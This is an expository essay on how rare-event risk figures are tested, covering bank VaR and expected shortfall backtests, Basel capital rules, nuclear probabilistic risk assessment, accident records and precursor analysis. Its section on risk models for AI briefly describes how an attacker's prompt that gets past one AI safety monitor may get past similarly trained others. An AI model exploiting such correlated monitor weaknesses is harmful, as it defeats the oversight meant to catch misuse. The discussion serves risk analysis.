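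O'Brien and Szerszeń later compared large American banks' VaR figures before and during the crisis. They found that the figures were highly conservative before the crisis but had too many exceptions during it, and that these came in clusters. A simple statistical model that raised its forecast soon after large swings in trading revenue had fewer exceptions during the crisis than the banks' figures, and its exceptions did not cluster.

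One likely reason is *historical simulation*, which applies past price changes to today's portfolio, typically giving equal weight to each day in the past year or more. In a 2010 survey, Pérignon and Smith found that 73% of the banks that disclosed their method used historical simulation. When markets suddenly become volatile, most days in the sample are still calm, so VaR rises too slowly.

A good long-run average can hide this problem. A bank with no exceptions for nine years and 25 in the tenth would match the stated 1% rate exactly over the decade, even though its loss forecasts were too high in every calm year and much too low in the crisis.

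Forecasts can also affect the losses they are meant to predict. Brinley Codd and Gimber describe how a rise in volatility in Japan in 2003 led banks using VaR models to sell government bonds at the same time. A model built on earlier price changes would have missed the effect of so many banks following similar models.

The penalty for exceptions is also hard to maintain in a crisis. After the market turmoil of March 2020, the European Central Bank temporarily reduced part of the multiplier for market-risk capital, and the European Union let supervisors disregard exceptions that did not come from faults in the model. This relief has a good statistical argument behind it. The Basel Committee noted in 1996 that a single sudden change in market conditions can cause many exceptions, so ten exceptions in one crash are weaker evidence against a model than ten unrelated ones. But if regulators always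 waive the penalty in a crash, banks have less reason to build models that respond quickly to one.

### Can anyone test expected shortfall?

After the crisis, regulators decided to base trading capital on expected shortfall because VaR doesn't measure how large the worst losses are. That began a dispute about whether expected shortfall could be backtested.

A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring rule gives its lowest expected penalty to a forecaster who states the true value. The average is elicitable, for example, because stating it minimizes the expected squared error. In 2011, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own.

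An example shows why. To keep the arithmetic simple, take expected shortfall to be the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. Portfolio A always loses $10, so its expected shortfall is $10. Portfolio B loses $20 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so its expected shortfall is also $10. If a scoring rule worked for expected shortfall, a forecast of $10 would score best on average for both portfolios.

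If a coin toss decides which portfolio the forecaster faces, the expected penalty is the average of the two earlier penalties, so a forecast of $10 must still minimize it. But the combined portfolio loses $20 in an eighth of cases and $10 in half. Its average loss over the worst half of cases is $12.50, so the scoring rule would reward the wrong forecast.

VaR has no such problem. If *y* is the loss and *v* the stated 99% VaR, one suitable penalty is

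0.01*v* + max(*y* − *v*, 0).

The expected penalty is lowest when *v* is the true VaR, and that minimum is exactly 1% of expected shortfall. In the bank example, with *v* at $10 million, the two terms average $0.1 million each, for a total of $0.2 million, or 1% of the $20 million expected shortfall. Expected shortfall can therefore be calculated from an ordinary average once VaR is known. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, with a penalty that depends on both forecasts.

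Acerbi and Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability was largely irrelevant to testing a bank's forecasts. Scoring rules are useful for ranking competing forecasts, but a regulator wants to know whether one bank's forecast is acceptable. Regulators judge this for VaR with the traffic-light test, which counts exceptions and doesn't use a scoring rule.

One of their tests adds up the losses on exception days. If a bank states a 97.5% expected shortfall of $20 million every day for 250 days, those losses should total about 250 × 0.025 × $20 million = $125 million. They found by simulation that, for many distribution shapes, losses under a correct model would exceed about 1.7 times the expected total, or $213 million here, roughly 5% of the time.

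Acerbi and Székely were right that expected shortfall is testable, but a year of daily trading provides little evidence for the test because only about six exceptions are expected. A single huge loss can dominate the total, and the total doesn't show whether losses were too frequent or too large.

### The revised rules

As a compromise, the Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, has banks calculate capital from expected shortfall but still backtest by counting VaR exceptions. The zones for the whole bank are the same as in 1996, and the multiplier rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red. The official test therefore does not directly check the size of losses beyond VaR, even though regulators adopted expected shortfall to account for it.

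Each trading desk must also pass its own backtest. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are generous. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times the stated rate, would stay within the first limit about 52% of the time.

The rules also limit how quickly VaR can respond to a crisis. Desks must calculate VaR for this test from the last 12 months of data, giving each day equal weight, and may not rescale the data in a way that shortens the period. These requirements prevent banks from choosing a convenient period.

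A newer check, the *profit and loss attribution test*, can be used without waiting for large losses. It compares each day's profit or loss under the risk model's pricing with the figure from the bank's main pricing systems for the same positions. A desk passes comfortably if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. The test provides useful evidence every day and can expose a missing source of risk, but it doesn't test the probability of an extreme price change.

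Banks and regulators have been slow to adopt all this. The EU's rules are due to apply from January 2027, after two postponements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) sets out temporary relief from then until the end of 2029. During that time, the attribution test is for monitoring only, because some desks had failed it for reasons that may have had little to do with faulty models. Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission was still working on its final reforms in early December 2026.

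In the UK, most of the package of bank rules applies from January 2027, but the part on internal trading models doesn't apply until January 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026). The regulator has also proposed extending the monitoring period for the attribution test from one year to three, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026). The US proposed its version in March 2026 but has not finalized it. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said she expected a vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

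Banks can avoid the tests by using the standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formula for capital. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already subject to the new rules, chose this approach. The European Commission describes adoption of internal models worldwide as "very limited". Risk managers expect the planned reforms to increase adoption only slightly, Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*. So many banks will not use trading forecasts to set their capital, even though these forecasts are unusually easy to test.

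### A loss once in 1,000 years

The same rules contain a probability that is almost impossible to test. When banks use their own estimates of borrowers' default risk, the Basel formula for loans sets capital to cover one year's losses with 99.9% probability, so losses should exceed that level only once in 1,000 years on average.

Backtesting a model that puts the chance of an exception at 0.1% a year would take 2,500 years to produce 2.5 expected exceptions, the number expected from a trading model every year. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without an exception to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher than 0.1%. Even if the true rate were 1% a year, ten times the stated figure, a bank would wait a century on average for the first exception. Combining the records of many banks adds less evidence than the number of banks suggests, because a recession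 hits most of them at once.

The formula instead extrapolates from ordinary default rates. If PD is a borrower's average annual probability of default and ρ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, the default rate in a one-in-1,000 year is

Φ[ (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(PD) + 3.09√ρ) / √(1 − ρ) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Banks can check PD against the number of defaults each year. The correlation is much harder to check, and the result depends heavily on it. For borrowers with an average default rate of 1%, the formula gives 9.0% in the extreme year if ρ is 0.12 and 17.6% if ρ is 0.24, the two ends of the range that the Basel rules use for large companies. The formula also assumes that a normal distribution describes the extreme years.

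In a 1999 report on credit models, the Basel Committee noted that backtesting them the way banks backtest trading models would require an impractical number of years of data. In 2005, it explained that it had set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates and other uncertainties in the model. The true chance that losses exceed a bank's capital may therefore be well above one in 1,000 a year.

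## Breaking a catastrophe into parts that can be tested

Engineers cannot wait for reactor meltdowns to find out how likely they are, so they break an accident down into smaller failures that are common enough to count, then calculate the accident's probability from those. They call this *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA). In the nuclear industry, its main result is the *core damage frequency*, the estimated rate, per reactor-year, of accidents that badly damage a reactor's fuel.

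### From a power cut to a damaged core

An *event tree* starts with an *initiating event* and follows it through the success or failure of each safeguard. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every ten years. Emergency generators should then start, but fail one time in 200. A steam-driven pump can take over, but fails one time in 50. As a last resort, the crew can connect a portable pump, but in one case out of ten they don't do it in time.

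| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Portable pump | Result | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0995 |
| Fail | Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.00049 |
| Fail | Fails | Works | Safe | 0.000009 |
| Fail | Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.000001 |

The last row is 1/10 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in a million per year. Each probability has to be conditional on everything that has already gone wrong. The crew's 1/10 must be their chance of failing in a dark plant with two broken systems, which may be much higher than their chance of failing in a drill.

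The figure of one in 200 for the generators comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a plant has two generators, which each fail one time in 20, and a shared fuel supply, which fails one time in 400. The plant loses emergency power if both generators fail or the fuel supply does. An AND gate in the tree multiplies the generators' probabilities, giving one in 400. An OR gate then adds the fuel supply's one in 400, for a total of one in 200. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

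A full PRA does this for many initiating events and adds up all the rows that end in core damage.

### One cause, several failures

Suppose a plant has three cooling subsystems, any one of which is enough, and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands.

Now suppose that 5% of one subsystem's failures have a cause that disables the other two as well, such as a flood or a maintenance error repeated on all three. This is a *common-cause failure*. With *q* as the failure rate of one subsystem and β as the shared fraction, the chance that all three fail is about

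β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]<sup>3</sup> = 0.0005 + 0.0000009,

or roughly one in 2,000. That is 500 times the original answer, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth subsystem would bring the independent estimate down to one in 100 million. If the shared cause disabled that one too, the true figure would still be about one in 2,000.

Engineers could not have found this error by testing each subsystem separately, however many tests they ran. In a million tests of each, they would record about 10,000 failures per subsystem, with or without a shared cause. If they tested all three together, they would see a triple failure about once in 2,000 attempts, so they would soon find the error. But by the rule of three, confirming the original figure of one in a million would take three million joint tests without a triple failure, and the fault tree was supposed to make such testing unnecessary.

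Engineers can also check what caused the failures they have recorded. This is more practical, but it has the same difficulty at low probabilities. If only 0.01% of failures had a shared cause, the one-in-a-million probability would double. Ruling that out would take about 30,000 recorded failures, none with a shared cause.

### Records of failed parts

The data for single components are fairly good. Idaho National Laboratory maintains failure statistics for American reactors, and its 2020 update mostly uses records from 2006 to 2020. The statistics cover how often pumps fail to start or to keep running, how often equipment is out of service for tests or maintenance, and how often initiating events occur. But many of the initiating events were so rare that the laboratory had to use records from before 2006. The figures are also industry averages, so a badly maintained plant could do much worse.

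Common-cause failures are scarcer, and nine countries pool their records of them in a database started in 1994. One study listed in OECD NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* examined 51 complete common-cause failures (those that disabled a whole group of similar components) caused by human errors made before the accident. The errors included wrong calibrations, wrong valve positions and maintenance mistakes. Such errors are hard to find by thinking about the hardware, so the database helps in finding causes as well as in estimating β.

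Analysts can also misapply these data in ways that overstate the risk. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure*, a 1986 report by one participant in the exercise, warns of two kinds of error that give extremely pessimistic results when analysts apply data from one system to another with a different number of redundant parts.

### Different analysts, same plant

Two analysts with the same data can draw different trees. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran a series of exercises to find out how much this matters. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, on systems reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and the modelling of whole accident sequences. In the second, ten teams worked on the same common-cause failure problems for the backup water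 supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

An exercise like this can show how much the answer depends on who calculates it, but not who is right, because nobody knows the true failure rate of Grohnde's water supply. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) compares the problem to marking essays, where two examiners may give the same grade and both misjudge how well the student knows the subject.

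A later study, the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), could compare predictions with real outcomes. It tested *human reliability analysis*, the part of a PRA that estimates how often people make mistakes. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, fourteen crews of licensed operators went through simulations of two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complicated version. Thirteen teams of analysts received the same detailed descriptions and predicted the probability that a crew would fail at each defined task. The crews did not know in advance which accidents they would face, and the staff who recorded their performance did not see the predictions.

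Even with the highest and lowest predictions for each task left out, the rest differed by a factor of ten or slightly more for one kind of accident and by a factor of up to about 100 for the other. No method's predictions were consistently cautious or optimistic, so a regulator could not correct for the differences by choosing a "conservative" method.

Many teams also underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. In one accident scenario, a tube bursts in a steam generator, and the crew has to identify and isolate that generator. All 14 crews did this in the simple version, but only seven did when they also lost the radiation readings that would normally identify the generator. Every crew failed the hardest task, for which one team had put the chance of failure at 2.5%. That team had assumed that a crew following the right written procedure would have no trouble understanding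 the situation. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, notes that the team's method was supposed to err on the side of caution.

The same team gave a 31% chance of failure for a task at which none of seven crews failed. That is weaker evidence of a mistake, since all seven would still have had a 7% chance of succeeding if the team was right. But most teams were too pessimistic about this task, because they assumed that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. All seven crews had missed an earlier deadline for starting emergency cooling, but they started it in time to prevent core damage. By then they had new information, and the standard way of modelling dependence took little account of that.

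The study provided very little evidence about the accuracy of predictions for the easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the NRC's 90% interval for the true failure rate runs from one in 10,000 to 13%, so predictions of one in 5,000 and one in ten would both have passed. The study therefore tested human reliability analysis mainly where failures are common, while a very low core damage frequency depends heavily on rare ones.

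It also could not easily separate the effect of a method from the effect of the team using it, because most methods were used by only one team. Liao's *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* describes an American follow-up in which at least two teams used each method.

### Are Japanese reactors seven times safer?

Differences in practice can also affect a whole country's figures. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared published core damage frequencies for 11 Japanese and 26 American reactors of the same general type and generation. They counted only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running at power, and left out internal flooding where they could. Their summary gives averages of 2.5 per million reactor-years for Japan and about 24 for the United States.

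The American summary does not match the paper's own list of plants:

| Core damage frequency per million reactor-years | Japan | US, as stated | US, from the listed plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.75 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Median | 3.0 | 17.5 | 14.4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 23.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest | 4.3 | 56 | 56 |

The stated minimum is too high because it leaves out the two units at Comanche Peak in Texas, and the stated average and median are also too high. The averages calculated from the listed plants differ sevenfold rather than ninefold, which is still a large gap.

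Narukawa and colleagues attribute the gap largely to how analysts build their models. Japanese failure rates for several important components, including emergency diesel generators and some pumps, tend to be lower than American ones, in some cases by about a factor of ten. Equipment added after the Fukushima accident is an improvement, but the effect of one major addition, a separate backup facility, was estimated at about a factor of two in an earlier assessment. Automatic switching of the cooling water source explains some of the variation within Japan, though several American plants have it too.

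Their case is plausible but circumstantial. They did not rerun the Japanese models with American data, so they cannot say how much each factor contributes. Low recorded failure rates could also reflect better maintenance, which would make the plants actually safer.

The dates of the figures may matter more than they allow. They found no clear trend over time, but most of the American figures come from licence applications made between 2001 and 2016, while the Japanese ones date from 2022 to 2025. Comanche Peak is the only American plant on the list with an application from the 2020s, and its figure is lower than those of seven of the 11 Japanese units. This is the only comparison from the same decade, and a single plant is weak evidence.

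Whatever the explanation, estimates of "three per million" for a Japanese reactor and "15 per million" for an American one are not enough to tell which is safer. Accident counts cannot settle it either, since 11 reactors would have one such accident on average about every 36,000 years at the Japanese rate and about every 5,000 years at the American rate.

### Risk models for AI

Several groups now want to assess AI in the same way. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a framework in which assessors trace paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give its basic formula:

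*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse | capability exists) × *P*(harm | misuse).

This is an event tree with three branch points. Because there is little history, assessors assign each scenario a broad band of likelihood, such as an order of magnitude, instead of an exact probability. Many of the inputs have to come from expert judgement.

The analogy with a reactor is weak in some places. An engineer can look up how often a pump fails, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. The network also changes whenever its developer retrains it. And unlike a pump, an AI system pursuing a goal may find a route to harm that is not in anyone's diagram.

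Independence is also harder to justify when there is an adversary. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use what they learned from 100 failed attempts to design the next one. A defence that stopped 99% of past attempts may stop fewer of the later ones. Likewise, if three monitoring models used as layers of AI safeguards were trained on similar data, a prompt that gets past one may well get past the others, and an attacker who finds such a prompt will keep using it. The shared fraction β would then rise over time, and estimates of it from old tests would be too low.

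Some links in a chain can still be tested. One common worry is that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons, and one link in that chain is whether a chatbot makes a novice better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this link with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

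The trial gives direct evidence about a link that people had mostly argued about from test scores, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. With groups of this size and so few people finishing, it would have missed a true doubling of the completion rate about 70% of the time. A later analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is precise by the standards of a risk model that works in orders of magnitude, but it is old, because the AI models dated from mid-2025 and their successors are much more capable.

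Other steps in the chain can't be tested directly. No trial can measure how many people with access to a chatbot want to cause mass death and would actually try. Researchers can't ethically let volunteers move from harmless stand-in tasks to a real weapon, or release one to see how far it spreads. They can study parts of these questions, for example through past attacks and natural outbreaks, but the probabilities in the formula are conditional on the earlier steps. Researchers therefore need the chance of success for someone who has both decided to attack and has AI help, and there is no record of such people to count.

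### The branch nobody drew

A tree can be missing a branch even if the numbers on all its other branches are correct. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the standard definition of risk in nuclear engineering, which is a set of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. A subscript *c* on the formula stands for "complete", meaning that the set includes all the important scenarios, but nothing in the calculation checks that it does.

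At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, for example, the operator's PRA before 2011 gave a core damage frequency of about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. The analysts had considered a total loss of power at a reactor. But they covered only events that began inside the plant, which left out earthquakes and tsunamis, and they analysed one reactor at a time, assuming that a neighbouring unit could supply electricity. After the tsunami, Units 1, 2 and 3 had no such supply. Even thousands of tests of every pump and generator in the model would have given the operator no information about the height of the next tsunami.

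If the inputs are right, the total for the listed branches is a lower limit on the risk. An analyst can use it to show that a system is too dangerous, but showing that the system is safe enough also requires an argument that the missing branches add little risk, which component tests cannot provide.

To look for missing branches, analysts can work forwards from each initiating event and backwards from each kind of harm, then check whether the two lists agree. Wisakanto and colleagues add a taxonomy of AI capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, so that assessors go through the whole range and not just the risks people already talk about. This is better than an unstructured discussion, but the taxonomy can have gaps too. Touzet and colleagues warn that a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, is a poor substitute for this kind of search, because the people writing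 it look for evidence of safety and may never examine a plausible route to failure.

Exercises with the whole system can reveal branches that analysts missed. At Halden, some crews were so absorbed in the steps for restoring the water supply that they did not react to abnormal water levels on the display in front of them. An analyst who assumes crews simply follow the procedure would leave this possibility out. Each discovery improves the tree, but it is hard to say how many branches are still missing.

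## Comparing computed accident rates with accident records

Power reactors have run long enough to allow a rough check of the accident rates engineers calculated for them. The first full calculation for American plants was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). It estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

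Commercial reactors of the kind the study covered had run for only about 200 reactor-years by then. The study called the absence of any fuel melting "significant". But by the rule of three, a record of that length with no melting shows only that the rate is below about one in 67 per reactor-year.

After Congress and others criticised the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed it had greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were scarce, and the study had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the electricity industry's research institute,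 EPRI, was more favourable, concluding that the results were probably quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by less than a factor of four.

In January 1979, ten weeks before part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings and announced that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still let staff use fault trees and event trees to compare accident sequences, but told them to note how hard it is to trust estimates "well below the values set by experience".

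The American record since then is compatible with the estimate that the NRC disowned. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, count one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at American water-cooled plants. If the rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, as estimated, there would be a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time. If it were one in 4,000, the top of that estimate's range, about one accident would be expected. The record is too short to distinguish between the two rates.

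### Raju's test

Reactor manufacturers publish much lower figures for their newer designs. Areva put the core damage frequency at about one in 1.4 million per reactor-year for its EPR, and Westinghouse put it at about one in two million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave one in ten million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared these figures with the worldwide record up to the end of 2012. He counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011). The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so the observed rate was about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years.

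To find out how strongly this counts against the manufacturers, Raju assumes that accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ per reactor-year. The chance of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is then

(λ*T*)<sup>*n*</sup> *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup> / *n*!.

He starts from a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally likely, and updates it on the record. If λ<sub>0</sub> is the claimed rate and λ<sub>0</sub>*T* is small, the probability that the true rate is no higher than claimed comes to about

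(λ<sub>0</sub>*T*)<sup>*n*+1</sup> / (*n* + 1)!.

For the EPR, the expected number of accidents worldwide, λ<sub>0</sub>*T*, is 0.0108. With eight accidents, the formula gives 5 × 10<sup>−24</sup>.

If Fukushima counts as one accident, *n* falls to six and the probability rises to 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, which is about 600,000 times higher but still negligible. Raju considers this count incorrect because the total includes the operating years of all three reactors. He is right for the average rate. But his formula also assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami caused all three, so six is the better number for judging the strength of the evidence.

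The flat prior is a weakness, because it puts almost all its weight on high accident rates. Even if there had never been an accident, the formula would give only a 1% probability that the rate was as low as Areva's figure. But with eight accidents, the choice of prior hardly matters. A prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely gives a probability of about 5 × 10<sup>−21</sup>.

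### Which accidents count

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, accept only five of Raju's eight accidents. They say that 10 to 30 fuel elements overheated at Greifswald but did not melt. At Saint-Laurent, the 1969 accident melted 50 kg of fuel out of more than 100 tonnes, and the 1980 accident affected one channel out of more than a thousand.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues list several definitions of core damage, ranging from the water level falling as low as the top of the fuel to large parts of the core melting through the reactor vessel. All describe actual or threatened damage to much of the core, which is a good reason to leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald.

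By January 2026, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation. There have been no further accidents of this kind since Fukushima, so Raju's calculation for the EPR now looks like this:

| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Probability that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list | 8 | 1 in 2,600 | 8 × 10<sup>−23</sup> |
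| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 3,400 | 3 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list | 5 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,900 | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |

The observed rate changes by less than a factor of three from the top row to the bottom. The last column changes enormously, but no row leaves a realistic chance that the world's reactors as a whole have been as safe as Areva's figure implies.

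### Old plants and missing floods

The NRC staff mainly object that calculations like this treat all reactors as interchangeable. Siu and colleagues point out that risk depends heavily on the details of each plant, and that operators have made many safety improvements, some after accidents and some after a PRA revealed a weakness. Recent computed figures for American plants range from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about one in 20,000, the same as in 1975.

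Differences between reactors are a good reason not to use the world average as an estimate for a particular plant. But the record still refutes a fleet-wide rate of one in a million, because predicted accidents can be added up across reactors with different rates. If every reactor's rate were below one in a million per year, the expected total over 20,551 reactor-years would be at most 0.02 accidents, and the chance of three or more independent accidents would be at most about one in 700,000.

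The accident record is much less informative about a fleet-wide rate of one in 20,000, which would give about one expected accident. At that rate, the probability of three or more accidents is about 8%, and of five or more about 0.4%. The conclusion here depends on how Fukushima is counted. Counting it as one accident leaves the estimate looking somewhat low, while counting it as three independent accidents nearly rules the estimate out.

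Another reply is that many computed figures were never meant to cover an accident like Fukushima. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) reports that many analysts around the world concentrated on events that begin inside the plant and did not consider it essential to analyse earthquakes and floods. A fair test of those calculations would leave out Fukushima and count only Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which gives a rate of about one accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

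The reply is fair to the analysts, but it implies that their figure was not the rate of core damage from all causes, which is what people who live near a reactor need to know. The reply also doesn't apply to Areva or Westinghouse, since Raju reports that both companies' assessments covered external hazards.

### A claim about a new design

None of Raju's 15,247 reactor-years came from an EPR or an AP1000, because the first reactors of both designs started up only in 2018. His conclusion that the record also rules out the manufacturers' figures for new reactors therefore goes too far.

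He tries to allow for progress in a second model, where the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability that the EPR's figure is right then rises to 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, or 10<sup>−11</sup> if Fukushima counts as one accident. But he assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early reactors. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the rate he observed, so this assumption largely rules out the improvement Areva claims before he considers any evidence. He may be right that no design is that much safer, but he cannot establish that from the accident record of older reactors.

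The new reactors' own record is also too short to provide much evidence. The two designs together have run for less than 100 reactor-years, and by the rule of three, it would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident to confirm Areva's figure.

Early failures can refute the estimated failure rate of a new design. In an example from Raju, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

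The older record still bears indirectly on new reactors, as evidence about the people and methods behind such estimates. General Electric calculated in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure, reasoning that three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi had a similar figure for its plant. Computed figures can also change a lot without any accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, describes two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The newer one, Watts Bar, was first calculated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than its sister plant, but only twice as likely after some recalculation.

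Raju also asks whether the manufacturers believe their own figures. Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. At a rate of one accident in ten million years, fair insurance for that sum would cost 2,500 rupees a year, or about $40 at the time. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even part of the liability. Their refusal suggests that they doubted the figures, but there are other explanations. Suppliers might fear that a future government would ignore the cap, or that a court would blame them for somebody else's mistake.

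### Scoring near misses

Meltdowns are rare, but events that could have led to one are much more common. Wheatley and colleagues collected 430 events at civilian power plants with some real relevance to core damage, compared with five core-damage accidents. In *accident precursor analysis*, analysts score each near miss by the computed probability that it would have become an accident.

At the invented plant whose event tree gave a core damage frequency of one in a million, the power might go out and the generators fail while the steam-driven pump works. The analyst would mark the power and the generators as failed in the model and recalculate. Core damage would then require both the steam-driven and portable pumps to fail. Their failure rates are one in 50 and one in ten, so the event's score is 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500.

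Analysts can score a hidden fault the same way, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* notes. If inspectors found that the steam-driven pump had been broken for six months, analysts would put the chance of core damage during that time at one in 40,000 instead of one in two million.

Adding up the scores and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimate of the core damage frequency that uses far more of the record than a count of meltdowns does. In the invented plant, the combined loss of outside power and generators should happen about once in 2,000 reactor-years, so a fleet of 100 such reactors should have about one every 20 years. If the fleet had five in 20 years, the estimate would rise to 5 × 1/500 ÷ 2,000, or five in a million per reactor-year. Engineers would learn, without waiting for a meltdown, that the original figure was probably too low.

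The five events were observed, but the score of one in 500 still comes from the event tree. If whatever disables the generators also tends to disable the pumps, so that the true chance of core damage after such an event is one in 20, the core damage frequency would be 25 times higher than the new estimate. Analysts would not discover this by counting more blackouts unless they also recorded how the pumps performed, and at one blackout per 2,000 reactor-years, such records build up slowly.

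Some near misses are not in the model. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the PRAs of American plants failed to capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors between 2000 and 2010. This is some of the best evidence on how much the trees leave out. Like the Good-Turing estimate, it measures how often something happens that is new to the analysts. It does not mean that 30% of the risk was missing, because the overlooked events may have been more or less dangerous than the others.

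Official severity ratings are a poor substitute for these scores. The international scale for nuclear events runs from 0 to 7, but a near miss cannot rate higher than 3, however close it came to disaster. The 2011 tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 10 km away. Daini avoided core damage because one of its external power lines survived and its staff did outstanding work. A precursor analysis would give this event a great deal of weight, whereas a list of accidents gives it none. The exact weight would depend on the analyst's estimate of the chance of losing the last power line.

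### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle had a much higher accident rate than any reactor, so its record is more informative. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of *Challenger*. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones.

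Feynman pointed out that with a failure rate of one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also cited earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Allowing for early mistakes and for special care with the shuttle, he thought a failure rate slightly below one in 100 might be achievable, but probably not one in 1,000.

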